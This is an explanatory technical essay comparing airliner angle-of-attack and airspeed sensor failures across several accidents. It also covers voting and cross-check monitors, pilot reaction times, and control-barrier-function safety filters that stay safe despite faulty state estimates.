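The estimate is much more accurate near the ground than in cruise. According to the BEA, one degree of angle of attack corresponds to about 5 knots on takeoff or approach but about 25 knots in cruise. At high speed the wing flies at a small angle, so each degree makes up a larger share of its lift. A one-degree vane error would hardly matter on approach, but at high altitude it would use up more than half of the 40-knot margin above the stall warning. Airbus therefore intends the scale for use below 25,000 feet, and a crew in the position of flight 447 would still have had to begin by setting pitch and thrust.

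In cruise, the inertial data are a better source for the first minute or so. The computer could keep the last wind it measured before the probes failed and subtract it from the ground speed to estimate airspeed. Investigators used a similar method after the accident, calculating the Mach number from ground speed, wind and temperature, and the result closely matched the recorded value. The estimate would slowly lose accuracy as the real wind changed, but flight 447 would have needed it only until the probes cleared.

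An angle-of-attack backup also needs working vanes, which flight 447 had. If the vanes had been frozen at 4°, as they were in the accident near Perpignan, the backup would have shown a constant, reassuring speed in level flight while the aircraft slowed toward a stall.

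## What the cases share and where they differ

The table compares the main flights, in order of how many sensors were wrong.

| Flight | Sensors wrong and sensors used | Fault detected? | Error | System's response | Crew's override | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air 610 and Ethiopian 302 (737 MAX) | One of two vanes wrong; MCAS used only that one | No | False intervention | Repeated nose-down trim | Trim switches for a few seconds, cutout switches permanently | 346 dead |
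| Qantas 72 (A330) | One of three air data units wrong; the protection averaged it with another | Almost every time | False intervention | Two nose-down elevator commands | Switching off the unit; the stick had no effect for about two seconds | At least 119 injured |
| Perpignan (A320) | Two of three vanes wrong; the protection used those two | No | Missed intervention | None, while the automatic trim moved fully nose-up | Nothing to override; the trim wheel could have helped | 7 dead |
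| Lufthansa 1829 (A321) | Two of three vanes wrong; the protection used those two | No; the computers rejected the correct vane | False intervention | Lasting nose-down command | Back-stick in part; switching off an air data unit | 4,000 feet lost, nobody hurt |
| Air France 447 (A330) | All three pitot probes wrong, all three vanes right | Yes, within two seconds | Missed intervention | Withdrew the protection | Full control, but no way to restore the protection | 228 dead |

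The number of faulty sensors is a poor predictor of both the outcome and how quickly the computers detect the fault. The deadliest cases began with a single faulty vane, while nobody was hurt on the Lufthansa flight, where two vanes had frozen. The computers on Air France 447 detected their fault fastest, even though every pitot probe had failed, because they checked the measured airspeed against what an airliner can physically do.

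According to the ATSB, Airbus's safety assessment for the A330 design covered the use of angle-of-attack values that were too high or too low, as well as the complete loss of the data. However, its estimates of how these conditions could arise were flawed.

### What a comparison of sensors can detect

The MAX's two angle-of-attack vanes can show only that they disagree, while the three on an Airbus allow a majority vote. A majority vote among n sensors tolerates at most (n − 1)/2 wrong ones, rounded down, which is none out of two, one out of three, and two out of five. If more sensors are wrong and they agree with each other, the vote selects their wrong reading.

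*Formal Analysis of a Fault-Tolerant Extension of the ROSACE Flight Controller* (Bozzano, Fall and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple voting rule of this kind. The paper adds tripled sensors to an open-source model of an airliner's autopilot in cruise. If exactly two of the three readings are within a set tolerance of each other, the voter outputs their midpoint. If all three agree, or no two do, it outputs the average of all three. Applied to the vanes at Perpignan, which read 4.2°, 3.8° and about 20°, the rule gives 4.0° and discards the correct reading of about 20°, just as it would discard a faulty one.

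Whether two faults defeat this voter depends on how similar they are. Bozzano and colleagues inject random noise, independent in each sensor, and a gradual drift toward zero. Two noisy sensors will often disagree with each other as well as with the healthy one, so the voter falls back on the average. Two sensors that drift at the same rate still agree with each other, so once they are far enough from the healthy sensor, the voter's output drifts toward zero with them.

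### The arithmetic of shared causes

Suppose each vane has a probability of 10⁻⁵ of failing in any given hour. Three vanes form three pairs, so the probability that two fail independently in the same hour is about

3 × (10⁻⁵)² = 3 × 10⁻¹⁰

This is below the 10⁻⁹ that regulators allow for a catastrophic failure. Now suppose that 1% of failures have a cause that also disables a second vane in the same way, such as water from the same wash. The probability of a double failure from shared causes is then

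0.01 × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁷

which is more than 300 times as high.

The 1% is only an illustration, but it shows why better or additional vanes of the same kind help so little. Halving each vane's failure rate cuts the probability of a wrong majority from independent failures to a quarter, but the probability of one from a shared cause only to half. With five vanes, three would have to fail independently to form a wrong majority, and the probability of that is about 10⁻¹⁴. The shared-cause probability stays at 10⁻⁷ if the cause reaches all five. For it to fall to 10⁻⁹, at most one failure in 10,000 could have a shared cause. To demonstrate this from service records, a manufacturer would need at least 10,000 failures, or a billion sensor-hours at the assumed rate.

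Even the figure for independent failures is optimistic for vanes, because it holds only if someone notices the first failure within an hour. A vane that freezes in cruise can go unnoticed until landing. Over a ten-hour flight, the probability that two of three vanes fail independently is 3 × (10⁻⁴)² = 3 × 10⁻⁸, or 3 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, which is already above the limit.

Airbus's assessment of the A330 put the probability of two air data units sending false angles at the same time below 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, according to the ATSB. The calculation relied on the unit manufacturers' analyses of how their equipment could fail. Such analyses examine components one at a time and, as the ATSB notes, generally deal with single failures. They do not cover water freezing in two vanes, because the vanes are not part of the units. Airbus had seen two vanes go wrong together on the A340 test flight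 of December 1991, 11 months before it completed the assessment. Those vanes recovered, so they would not have appeared on a list of broken parts.

The frozen-vane events suggest that the real rate of double failures was higher than the assessed 10⁻⁹ per hour. The A330 and A340 had flown 28 million hours by 2009, which should produce 0.03 double failures at that rate and about three at 10⁻⁷. In 2012, all the vanes on an A330 stuck during a climb. Even if the fleet's total hours had doubled by then, the chance of such an event at 10⁻⁹ per hour would have been only about 6%. One event in somewhat more than 28 million hours suggests a rate of up to 3.5 × 10⁻⁸, between the assessment and the illustration above. One event is too few to establish the rate, and the count probably misses some cases, because vanes that freeze and thaw during an uneventful cruise leave little trace. The A320 family,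 for which Airbus had identified the same double-failure scenario, had two more events, at Perpignan and on Lufthansa 1829.

### A physically different source

A data source that works on a different principle can keep working when the vanes fail together. If vanes freeze together at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour and an independent check catches 99% of these cases, the undetected remainder is 10⁻⁹ per hour. A 99% detection rate is poor by aviation standards, but the check reduces this risk more than any number of extra vanes would, because those could freeze too.

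Raab and Fezans, of the German Aerospace Center (DLR), tested three such checks on recorded data from the center's own A320. Each compares the vane with something computed from other measurements:

- The inertial angle comes from the aircraft's attitude and its velocity relative to the ground. It needs no probe in the airflow, but it leaves out the wind.
- The synthetic angle comes from the lift equation. The computer works out the lift from the measured accelerations and the aircraft's mass, then asks which angle would produce it at the current dynamic pressure. The team fitted its lift model to more than 360 flight maneuvers.
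- The rate check compares how fast the vane's reading changes with how fast it should change, given the aircraft's rotation and acceleration.

All the sensors worked normally in these flights. The aim was to see how large the differences become when nothing is wrong, because a monitor must tolerate at least that much to avoid false alarms.

| Check | Abrupt elevator inputs | 20° banked turn in a 42-knot wind | Slowing from 133 to 112 knots, close to the stall |
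|---|---|---|---|
| Inertial angle | Up to about 1° off | About 1.8° off | Near zero |
| Synthetic angle | About 0.3° off, with a peak of 1.2° | Near zero | Nearly 2° off |
| Rate of change | Up to about 1° per second off | At most 0.15° per second off | At most 0.3° per second off |

The checks have different weak points, which is a reason to use them together. In the turn, the vane read 3.4° and the inertial angle was 5.2°, although the wind was steady. As the aircraft banked, part of the sideways wind pointed along its vertical axis, and the inertial calculation did not account for that part. The paper describes this case as far from extreme.

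Near the stall, lift stops rising in proportion to the angle of attack. The model did not account for this, so its synthetic angle was too low and a working vane appeared to read almost 2° too high. A monitor with too tight a tolerance would reject the vane at that point and could disable the protection just before a real stall, when it matters most.

With a tolerance of just over 2°, either angle could still have revealed the large errors on Lion Air 610 and at Perpignan, but not the one-degree error on Lufthansa 1829.

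The rate check was the steadiest of the three, but it has difficulty detecting a fault when the angle of attack changes slowly. As the test aircraft decelerated, its angle of attack rose from 9° to 17.5° at little more than 0.1° per second. A frozen vane would have shown no change, and the discrepancy of 0.1° per second would have been smaller than the normal fluctuation of 0.3°. The monitor would have to accumulate the difference over many seconds, which would delay its alarm. Raab and Fezans also say that the check still needs tests with real or simulated faults. They measured the risk of false alarms, not the share of faults detected.

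A synthetic angle of attack also depends on knowing the wing's lift characteristics. Jackson and Hoffler (2017), in *Flight Test Results of Direct-Measure and Derived Angle-of-Attack Systems*, flew a Cessna R182 light aircraft for the FAA and calculated its angle of attack from the accelerations, airspeed, weight and wing area. They had to calibrate the lift in flight for different positions of the flaps and landing gear. With the flaps retracted, the estimate matched a calibrated probe very well up to the stall. With the flaps extended, the probe reached the limit of its output near the stall and could no longer serve as a reference for the estimate.

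Different sources can also share inputs and causes of error. The synthetic angle uses dynamic pressure, which comes from the pitot probes. In the BEA's example of probe icing, the display shows 97 knots instead of 272, so the computed dynamic pressure is about an eighth of the true value and the required lift coefficient appears about eight times too large. The synthetic angle would then disagree with three working vanes. The inertial angle would be unaffected, since it uses no air data. Ice on the wing is harder to deal with, because it can change the lift that the model relies on during the same flight in which it freezes a vane.

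### Four responses to a doubtful state

When a sensor reading may be wrong, the software can act on it anyway, hold the last good value, act with limited authority or disengage. All four responses occurred in these cases, and each has a different drawback.

Software usually acts on bad data because nothing has marked the data as bad. The damage then depends on the feedback from the sensor. A stuck vane's reading does not change when the software lowers the nose, so MCAS kept trimming and the protection on Lufthansa 1829 kept pushing the nose down. At Perpignan, the protection also relied on bad data, but the result was that it stayed inactive.

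Holding the last value suits faults that end quickly, but how long a hold can safely last depends on how fast the true state may change. In the DLR deceleration, the angle of attack changed by less than 0.2° in 1.2 seconds, the length of the A330's hold. In the abrupt elevator test, the aircraft pitched at almost 10° per second. If the angle of attack kept pace, the held value could be about 12° out of date by the end of the hold. Airbus therefore required a fresh value after each hold, and on Qantas 72 that value was another spike. A hold does not protect against a frozen vane, because the vane's output stays at its last value after the hold ends.

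Limiting a system's authority restricts the effect of errors that get through. The limit can apply to the size of a command, its duration or the number of repetitions, and leaving out one of these can make the others ineffective. MCAS had a limit on each activation but none on the total. The limits on the A330's commands kept the Qantas upsets short, but the first one still threw people against the ceiling. Tight limits can also leave a system too weak to help when the danger is real. Boeing raised the original MCAS limit because it was too small for slow flight near a stall.

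Withdrawing the function prevents false interventions but also removes its help. This matters little on the redesigned MAX, which meets the stall requirements without MCAS. It mattered a great deal on Air France 447, because the A330's protection had replaced the increasing stick force that warns pilots of low speed, and the crew was left with neither. Withdrawing a function is therefore a greater loss when it replaces an older safeguard than when it adds to one.

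Whether the software should continue or withdraw also depends on which error does more harm. For MCAS, a false activation was far worse than a missed one, so withdrawing at the first disagreement was an easy decision. For stall protection, both errors can be fatal, so neither choice is always safe. If the software does withdraw, it should at least display which measurement is bad, because the crew may have no better diagnosis. The computers on flight 447 had a diagnosis within two seconds but never displayed it.

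### The pilot as backup

Each of these responses eventually requires the pilots to act. In *Human Factors Information and Processes*, a review for the FAA, Cardosi, Yahoodik and Lennertz (2024) examined the evidence on pilot response times. In simulator studies from the early 1980s, pilots took 2 to 3 seconds to detect an alert that required immediate action, 5 to 6 to decide what to do and 1 to 2 to begin doing it. Cardosi and colleagues concluded that designers should allow 8 to 11 seconds in total.

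Boeing had allowed three seconds for pilots to react. A pilot who met the 8-to-11-second standard would not touch the trim switch until most or all of a full MCAS activation was over. By this measure, the captains of Lion Air 610 and Ethiopian 302, who first trimmed after about 10 and 12 seconds, were not slow. On Qantas 72, the false command lasted 1.8 seconds, less time than a pilot needs just to detect an alert, and the captain reacted at once only because he was already flying by hand.

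Those 8 to 11 seconds also depend on the alert having a clear meaning. Cardosi and colleagues describe a French simulator study in which an automatic function unexpectedly leveled the aircraft during a descent to keep it from flying too fast. Only 7 of 16 pilots understood what was happening and reduced the speed, taking 18 seconds on average. The participants came from an aerospace engineering school and some had very little experience with automation, so airline crews might do better. But the participants faced only one puzzling movement, while the MAX crews also faced several false warnings. For the A320 that ditched in the Hudson River in 2009, the NTSB allowed the crew 35 seconds to recognize the bird strike and loss of thrust and decide what to do, although the review found no data behind that number.

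Strong startle can impair thinking for up to 30 seconds, according to research cited by the Flight Safety Foundation. The BEA used startle to explain the excessive inputs of the pilot flying on Air France 447, in a passage quoted in *Surprise Startle and Resilience*. Thirty seconds was long enough for that aircraft to climb more than 2,000 feet and lose 50 knots.

Tests probably overstate how quickly pilots can act as the backup when sensor data is faulty. In an A320 simulator experiment with 16 pilots, reported in the Flight Safety Foundation's *Managing the Unexpected*, test pilots responded to unreliable airspeed in little more than half the time that airline pilots needed. The groups were small, but the difference matters if a manufacturer uses its own test pilots to rate a hazard. Simulators also bias the results, because pilots in them expect something to go wrong. David Woods, who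 studies human-machine systems at Ohio State University, estimates that a response that takes 5 to 10 seconds in a simulator might take twice as long in real flight, according to Aviation Week's *Handling Surprises In The Real World*.

Pilots can still be a useful backup. The crew of Lion Air 043 stopped MCAS without knowing it existed, and the crews in 13 earlier cases of unreliable airspeed on A330s and A340s kept their aircraft within the flight envelope. The Lufthansa crew regained normal control with advice from the ground. These crews had enough height, a control that worked while they worked out what to do, or a failure that ended by itself.

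Pilots work out what to do faster when they get a good cue. In the French study, every pilot responded correctly once a cockpit cue alerted them to the conflict between their input and the automation. The review also describes early tests of a collision-avoidance system that issues commands to climb or descend, in which pilots took one to seven seconds to respond. With a later version that warned them of the other aircraft 40 seconds in advance, they responded in less than two seconds, though they also had practice from receiving several commands in a session. In real flight, the procedure that Airbus issued after Qantas 72 similarly let another crew switch off a faulty unit within half a minute.

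In *How Past Loss of Control Accidents May Inform Safety Cases*, Holloway and Johnson use five American accidents between 1989 and 2003 to propose a stricter standard for advanced flight controls. The control system must have accurate and timely information about the health of the aircraft's systems, pilots must understand what the control system can do, and it must perform no less safely than a good pilot. MCAS met none of these requirements. The third is harder to apply to stall protection, which can be safer than a good pilot on most flights but less safe on the few with bad data. On Qantas 72, for example, the captain had already chosen the right instruments when the computers overrode him.

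Alaska Airlines flight 261, one of the five accidents, also shows why a control system should not leave a crew to find the solution. The aircraft's stabilizer jammed in 2000, and the crew tried various procedures to free it before the aircraft crashed. The NTSB concluded that pilots without clear guidance may experiment in ways that worsen the condition of a controllable aircraft. The Lufthansa pilots were in a similar position when they reset two flight control computers. The reset did no harm, but they could not have known that beforehand.

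### The case for keeping protection

Accident investigations concentrate on flights where something failed. When a protection prevents a stall, investigators may have nothing to examine, so its benefits have to be estimated from accident rates.

Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) divides jets into four generations, the fourth being fly-by-wire aircraft with envelope protection. Fatal loss-of-control accidents are 91% less frequent per flight in the fourth generation than in the third. Fourth-generation jets had made more than 293 million flights by the end of 2025 and had no such accident in the last ten years. Third-generation jets had about 0.06 per million flights over the same decade. At that rate, the roughly 21 million fourth-generation flights in 2025 would have led to slightly more than one fatal loss-of-control accident.

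Comparing the two generations within a single decade is fairer than comparing them across the whole history of the jets, because both then flew under similar rules and in the same airspace. But they still differ in other ways besides their protections, and the figures come from a manufacturer whose aircraft made 79% of the fourth-generation flights in 2025. A year without such accidents is also not unique to protected aircraft. According to ITTN's *IATA Figures Show 2025 was a Very Safe Year for Air Transport*, the airline association IATA recorded no loss-of-control accidents in 2025, for only the second time.

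More seriously, the statistics largely leave out the failures described here. Airbus excludes an accident from the loss-of-control category if its main cause was a system or component failure, and a crash caused by false sensor data might be classified that way. It counts the 737 MAX as a third-generation aircraft. It also leaves out demonstration and acceptance flights, and therefore the Perpignan accident. The record is thus better evidence that protections prevent ordinary loss of control than that they add little risk of their own.

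Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) offers a rough check because it gives the rate, for each type of aircraft, of accidents of every kind in which the aircraft was lost and people died.

| Type | Envelope protection in the Airbus sense | Fatal hull losses | Per million departures |
|---|---|---|---|
| A320 family, before the neo | Yes | 14 | 0.07 |
| 737 NG | No | 11 | 0.08 |
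| 737 MAX | No, but MCAS | 2 | 0.27 |

The first two rates are too close to tell apart with so few accidents. They suggest that the overall advantage of a protected aircraft over a good unprotected one from a similar period is much smaller than 91%. The Airbus figures could still be right, because runway accidents and flights into terrain can hide a difference in loss-of-control accidents. The MAX rate is based on only two accidents.

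The cases support keeping stall protection on aircraft designed around it. On the Airbus flights in the first table, protections that acted on false data injured at least 119 people but killed nobody. The 235 deaths occurred on the two flights where the protection was unavailable when the wing stalled, although on Air France 447 the computers at first lacked the Mach number the protection needed. The cases support the opposite conclusion for MCAS, a dispensable function whose false activations led to 346 deaths.

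## Safety filters in control theory when the state estimate is wrong

Control theorists also build action filters, and they can prove that their filters keep a system safe. These proofs are useful for thinking about faulty sensors because their assumptions are explicit. The standard proof assumes that the filter knows the true state x, but since 2020 several research groups have designed filters that stay safe when the estimate x̂ is somewhat wrong.

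### The barrier condition

The designer first chooses a function h of the state that is zero or positive when the system is safe and negative when it is not. The states with h(x) ≥ 0 form the safe set. For stall protection that limits the angle of attack to 15°, h can be 15° minus the angle of attack.

To keep h from becoming negative, the filter has to control how fast it falls. The rate of change ḣ depends on the state and on the command u, and the barrier condition is

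ḣ(x, u) ≥ −k · h(x)

where k is a positive constant. Far from the limit, h may fall quickly. Closer to the limit it may fall only slowly, and at the limit it may not fall at all. If the condition always holds, h stays at or above h(0) · e^(−kt), which shrinks toward zero but never becomes negative. Theorists call h a control barrier function if every safe state has at least one available command that meets the condition.

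Usually many commands meet it, and the filter picks the one closest to the pilot's command u_p:

F(u_p, x) = the u that minimizes ‖u − u_p‖² subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −k · h(x)

The filter leaves a pilot's command unchanged if it already meets the condition. For most vehicle models the condition is linear in u, so a small onboard computer can solve the problem hundreds of times a second.

*Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Dean, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) restates the standard guarantee that a system starting in the safe set never leaves it if its controller meets the barrier condition without sudden jumps between neighboring states. This condition depends on the true state. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada, 2025) points out that real systems often have only noisy or estimated values.

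### A 15-degree limit with a false reading

A very simple model shows what happens when the filter receives a false value. Let u be the rate at which the controls change the angle of attack α, in degrees per second, and let k be 1 per second. With h = 15° − α, the barrier condition becomes

u ≤ 15° − α

At an angle of attack of 5°, the pilot may raise the angle by up to 10° per second, at 14° by only 1° per second, and at 15° not at all. The filter applies this rule to the reading α̂ because it has no other measure of the angle.

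| Situation | True angle | Reading | Highest rate the filter allows | Highest rate that is safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy vane | 5° | 5° | +10° per second | +10° per second |
| Vane 21° too high | 2.3° | 23.3° | −8.3° per second | +12.7° per second |
| Vane stuck in cruise | 16° | 4° | +11° per second | −1° per second |

The second row shows a false intervention, using the offset from Lion Air 610 and the true angle from Qantas 72. The pilot only wants to hold the angle steady (u_p = 0), but the filter commands the nose down at 8.3° per second. As the nose drops, the reading falls too, and the intervention fades out when the reading reaches 15°, at a true angle of −6°.

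In the third row, the filter lets the pilot go on raising the nose although the wing is already past the limit.

If a vane freezes above the limit, for instance at 16°, the filter wrongly intervenes and commands −1° per second for as long as the vane stays frozen. The false intervention on the Lufthansa flight was similar.

In all these cases the filter solves its optimization correctly and meets the barrier condition for α̂ at every moment, so a check of the software would find no error.

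### Adding a margin for the error

Dean and colleagues proposed a filter that allows for a wrong estimate. They assume that nobody knows the error but that the designer knows a bound on it, ‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ε. They also need to know how fast the terms of the barrier condition can change from one state to the next. In simplified notation, their condition is

ḣ(x̂, u) − ε · (L₁ + L₂ · ‖u‖) ≥ −k · h(x̂)

L₁ covers the terms that do not involve the command, and L₂ covers the command's effect. Larger commands need a larger margin because an error in the state estimate can also make the command's predicted effect wrong. A function h for which commands with the required margin exist is a measurement-robust control barrier function.

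Moving from the estimated state to the true one can worsen the barrier condition by at most ε · (L₁ + L₂ · ‖u‖), and the new condition includes a margin of exactly that size. The true state therefore meets the original condition and stays in the safe set, as long as the error never exceeds ε.

In the 15° example, L₁ is 1 per second and L₂ is zero, so the condition becomes

u ≤ 15° − ε − α̂

The margin lowers the limit by the largest expected error. If the limit is 15° and the largest expected error is 2°, the filter holds the reading below 13°, so the true angle stays below 15° even if the vane reads 2° too low.

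The first hardware test used a Segway, a self-balancing two-wheeled vehicle. Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, drove it at 1 meter per second toward a line 2 meters from the origin. A camera system estimated its position, and the team assumed an error of at most 0.4 meters. With the ordinary filter, the Segway crossed the line after 6.7 seconds, although its estimated position stayed on the safe side. With the margin, both the true and the estimated position stayed safe.

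Cosner and colleagues chose the 0.4-meter error bound by comparing the camera's estimate with a motion-capture system, which they treated as the truth. A laboratory can make this comparison in advance, but the resulting bound applies to a camera that works as it did during calibration and gives little indication of how wrong a broken camera could be.

Learned perception makes the error bound harder to justify. Dean and colleagues trained a model on 800 labeled images to estimate a simulated Segway's position and pitch from a virtual camera, and assumed an error bound ε of 0.2. The ordinary filter let the Segway leave its safe range of pitch angle and pitch rate, while the robust filter kept it inside. The largest error in the robust run was 0.201, just above the assumed bound, so the safety proof did not strictly cover that run.

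Machine-learning research usually reports a model's average error, but the proof needs a limit on the error at every state the vehicle can reach. Dean and colleagues use a simplified model of this limit:

error ≤ L · γ + σ / √N

Here N is the number of training examples within a distance γ of the current state, L measures how quickly the error can change between nearby states, and σ reflects the noise in the training data. Quadrupling N halves the second term and leaves the first unchanged. Where N is zero, the formula gives no bound. The designer therefore has to collect data throughout the safe set, and most densely where the filter can tolerate the least error.

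### Why a margin cannot replace fault detection

Setting ε to 21° to protect against the Lion Air fault would prevent normal flight even with perfect vanes. The limit on the reading would be 15° − 21° = −6°, and the filter would force the nose down at any higher reading, including the 2 to 3° at which airliners cruise.

At a correct reading of 2.3°, this filter requires −8.3° per second, the same rate the ordinary filter required when the vane read 21° too high. The margin therefore makes a rare false intervention permanent. If the vane then develops the offset, the filter keeps reducing the angle until the reading is −6° and the true angle is −27°. The proof still holds, because it shows only that the angle stays below 15°.

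This does not show up in the mathematics. Dean and colleagues derived the largest error for which a command that meets the robust condition is certain to exist, but this example has no such limit, because a command that lowers the nose fast enough always meets the condition, whether or not the aircraft can usefully fly that way.

A margin works much better with a monitor that rejects large errors. Suppose a monitor compares the vane with an independent estimate and rejects the vane if they differ by more than 2°, about the tolerance needed for the DLR flight data. The independent estimate may itself be 2° off, so a vane error of up to 4° can go undetected. With ε = 4°, the limit on the reading is 11°, just above the 1 to 10° range of ordinary flight. However, if the vane were correct, a crew pulling back to clear a hillside could use only 11° of the available 15°.

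The monitor also has to be fast. The A330's computers waited one second before rejecting a unit. In that second, the example filter without a margin would lower the true angle from 2.3° to about −3°.

Nanayakkara and colleagues propose a robust control barrier function that doesn't require the designer to choose an error bound in advance. It adds a margin that depends on how strongly the command affects h, with two constants that the designer can tune. They prove that the system stays in the original safe set when errors are small. When errors are larger, up to a second threshold, it stays in a larger set that extends somewhat beyond the limit. The designer needs an error bound only to determine which guarantee applies.

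In the simulations, a wheeled robot followed a winding path that partly lay outside a permitted corridor, while a deliberate error made its position look safer than it was. The ordinary filter let the robot leave the corridor at an error level of 0.1. Stronger margins kept it inside up to higher error levels, but with the strongest margin and a small error, the robot stayed near the middle and stopped following the path. Very large constants can also be harmful because they make the commands react sharply to small changes in the estimate.

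Whether a gradual loss of safety is useful depends on what lies beyond the limit. In the 15° example, this kind of margin again lowers the limit, say to 11°. The true angle can then reach 17° if the vane reads 6° too low, and 32° if it reads 21° too low. A robot that strays 10 centimeters beyond a marked line may do no harm, but a wing stalls well before 32°. If the vane is frozen at 4°, the error grows with the true angle, and neither guarantee applies unless something else limits that angle.

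### One command for every possible state

A fixed margin can also be more cautious than necessary. Tan, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2026), in *A Duality-Based Optimization Formulation of Safe Control Design with State Uncertainties*, instead look for one command that meets the barrier condition at every state consistent with the estimate.

Their example has a single state x, which should stay between −1 and 1 and changes according to

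ẋ = x(x − 1.05)(x + 1.05) + (1 − x²)u

The estimate is 1, and the true state lies between 0.95 and 1.05. At x = 1 the factor 1 − x² is zero, so the command seems to have no effect. The measurement-robust condition has no solution there because it requires a margin that the command cannot supply.

Yet u = 2 is safe for every possible state. If x is 1.05, the command pulls it back toward the safe set. If x is 0.95, the command pushes it outward, but its natural inward drift cancels the push and x barely moves. Any command between about 0.5 and 2.4 would also be safe.

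The usual margins exclude this solution because they combine worst cases that cannot occur together. The state at which the command does the most harm also has room to spare. Tan and colleagues avoid this problem by tracking which values belong to the same state. This requires infinitely many conditions, one for each possible state, but they show how to convert these into a problem a computer can solve in flight when the range of values has a simple enough shape.

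### Two limits and no safe command

Sometimes no better method can find a safe command, because none exists. Suppose the aircraft in the 15° example is flying low toward rising ground. At its present speed and weight, the lift equation converts the climb it needs into a minimum angle of attack, say 6°. The height limit then becomes a second barrier function, h₂ = α − 6°, and the two conditions together are

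6° − α ≤ u ≤ 15° − α

If the filter knows α, it always has a range of 9° per second to choose from. If it knows only that α lies between a and b, the command has to satisfy the height limit at a and the stall limit at b:

6° − a ≤ u ≤ 15° − b

A command that is safe for every angle of attack from a to b exists only if b − a is at most 9°, the distance between the two limits. A healthy vane with an error of up to 2° either way meets this condition, since the range is only 4° wide. But suppose one vane reads 4°, another reads 20°, and either could be right. At 4°, the nose has to come up by at least 2° per second to clear the ground, while at 20° it has to go down by at least 5° per second to end the stall, so a compromise of −1.5° per second is wrong in both cases.

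The conflict exists only because the aircraft is low. Several thousand feet above the ground, it would not yet need the minimum angle, so lowering the nose would be safe whichever vane is right.

A safety filter must send a command even when its conditions conflict. Dean and colleagues add a variable that lets the filter violate the safety condition at a high penalty. The optimization then always has a solution, but the safety guarantee does not hold when the filter violates the condition.

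*Fault Tolerant Neural Control Barrier Functions for Robotic Systems* (2024) describes another approach, which runs several estimators in parallel, each leaving out the sensors that one assumed fault pattern would affect. If no command is safe under all their estimates, the system compares the estimates in pairs, using an extra estimator for each pair that leaves out both groups of suspect sensors. Ten fault patterns would need 45 extra estimators. The comparison resolves the conflict by identifying the faulty sensors, so it is a form of fault detection, and it can detect only the fault patterns that the designer listed.

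### A drone that trusts no single sensor

Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Safety Filter*, tested a safety filter on a drone whose sensor data an attacker might falsify. The filter assumes that at most a given number of measurements are false, but makes no assumption about which ones. It tries leaving out each possible set of that many measurements and keeps the remaining combinations that fit the drone's recent commands and a model of its motion. It then requires the command to be safe for every state these combinations allow.

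The drone flew a square route with corners at 2.8 meters, inside a boundary 3 meters from the center in each direction. It had eight measurements, two each of position and velocity along two axes, and the team falsified one position measurement at a time. When that measurement was stuck at 2.5 meters, multiplied by 0.25 or shifted by 1.5 meters, the drone crossed the boundary despite an ordinary safety filter. With the secure filter, it returned to the permitted area and continued its route, though it stayed further from one side when the measurement was shifted.

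The stuck value resembles the reading from a frozen vane, because it lay inside the permitted range and so did not trigger the ordinary filter. The test was easier than an aircraft's situation in one respect, because both sets of measurements were copies of the same signal and agreed perfectly until the team altered one. Two real sensors would differ slightly and could fail together.

The proof depends on the assumed number of false measurements and on there always being a safe command. When there was none, the drone switched to a zero-velocity command. That is sensible for a quadrotor, which can hover, but an airliner has to keep moving forward to stay in the air.

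For three vanes, the same reasoning gives results that depend heavily on the assumed number of faults. The table covers only the readings at a single moment and uses the 15° limit.

| Readings | At most one vane wrong | At most two vanes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2°, 3.8° and a correct 20° (Perpignan) | Only about 4° is possible: missed intervention | 20° is also possible: nose-down command, correctly |
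| 50.6° and two correct readings of 2.3° (Qantas 72) | Only 2.3° is possible: no intervention, correctly | 50.6° is also possible: false intervention |

A filter that allows for one faulty vane gives the same result as voting. Allowing for two would have helped at Perpignan, but it also lets a single bad vane push the nose down when the two good vanes disagree with it. The filter can resolve some of these cases by using the history of readings and commands, but this, like a monitor for stuck vanes, helps little in smooth cruise.

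### Collisions or indecision

*Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) compares several of these filters in the same simulations. It finds that filters which add a margin at the estimated state tend to allow collisions as the error grows. Filters that require a single command to be safe for every possible state are safer, but they can keep the vehicle from committing to a way around an obstacle. If the obstacle is straight ahead and its position is uncertain, steering left is correct for some possible states and wrong for others, so the vehicle slows down or stops.

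Two compromises have been proposed. The first uses the worst case over all possible states for the part of the barrier condition that does not depend on the command, and the state estimate for the command's effect. It can then check each chosen command, and any that passes is provably safe for every possible state. The second, which has no formal guarantee, replaces the worst-case calculation with a neural network. The network is trained first to imitate the calculation, then on simulated runs with penalties for both unsafe true states and unnecessary changes to the original command.

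In the main test, a simulated quadrotor with 12 state variables had to fly past an obstacle while staying within attitude and altitude limits. Each result comes from 1,000 runs. In a simpler two-dimensional test, an error level of 0.3 meant errors of up to 0.3 meters along each axis, more than the obstacle's radius of 0.25 meters.

| Filter | Unsafe runs, error level 0.1 | Unsafe runs, error level 0.3 | Timed out, error level 0.3 | Computing time per step |
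|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 81.9% | 0% | 0.01 ms |
| Ordinary barrier function | 0.1% | 17.7% | 0% | 0.47 ms |
| Robust barrier function, small margin | 0% | 15.5% | 0% | 0.51 ms |
| Robust barrier function, large margin | 0% | 3.8% | 0% | 0.59 ms |
| One command for every possible state | 0% | 0% | 2.0% | 45.28 ms |
| Worst case for one part only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.27 ms |
| Neural network | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.57 ms |

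The filter from Tan, Nanayakkara and colleagues, which needs a single command that works for every possible state, was as safe as the two new filters. Its main drawback was that each step took 45 milliseconds to compute, so it could run only about 22 times a second, slightly less often than the A330's computers compared their vane readings.

Rober, How and a different colleague had earlier developed GUARDIAN, a filter for learned perception models that an attacker may try to fool. It works only for vehicles with a single control input. In the simpler test, where the vehicle had two, GUARDIAN allowed collisions, and the vehicle often failed to reach the goal in time.

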